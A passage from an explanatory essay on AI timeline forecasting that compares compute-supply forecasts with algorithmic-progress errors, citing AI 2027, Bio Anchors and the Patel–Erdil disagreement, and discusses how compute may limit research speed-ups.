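Forecasters have been fairly good at predicting the supply of chips. The *AI 2027* compute forecast put the world's stock at the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated it at about 15 million. *AI 2027* predicted 2.25-fold growth a year, while the recent rate has been about 3.3-fold. A tenfold increase takes 34 months at the predicted rate and 23 months at the recent one. That difference moves a forecast by about a year, but forecasts for full automation differ by more than a decade.

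Misjudging what the chips will achieve can cause a much larger error. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would have enough compute to train human-level AI, using comparisons with the brain and other biological processes. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that she got the trend in compute about right, but her date in the 2050s now looks some twenty years too late. She had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. Over five years, a 30% annual improvement makes the same chips about 4 times as effective, while a 200% improvement makes them 243 times as effective.

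The team behind *AI 2027* reports the same imbalance. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* says that most of the team's uncertainty about dates comes from not knowing what abilities a given amount of compute will produce. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about compute, and weighting all 15 equally raised the average pace of progress from about 65% to 75% of what was predicted. The compute predictions were therefore probably more accurate than the rest.

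Patel and Erdil differ mostly over premise 5. Patel expects the abilities that solved mathematics to spread to AI research and then to everything else by 2030. Erdil expects ordinary jobs to need practical skills that improve more slowly. More chips would help under either view, but neither man's date depends on an unusual estimate of how many chips there will be.

Forecasters who agree that agents will soon be able to do research disagree about how much compute will limit the speed-up. Aschenbrenner expects limited experiments to hold it to roughly ten times, at least at first, while the *AI 2027* compute forecast predicts 2,000 times by the end of 2027. In the formula for research labour and compute given earlier, a limit of ten corresponds to a ρ of about −0.3 and a limit of 2,000 to about −0.09. The larger figure also assumes much more intelligent researchers, so the two are not fully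 comparable. Even so, the difference in ρ is enough to separate a fast decade of progress from an explosion within a year, and nobody can yet measure it.
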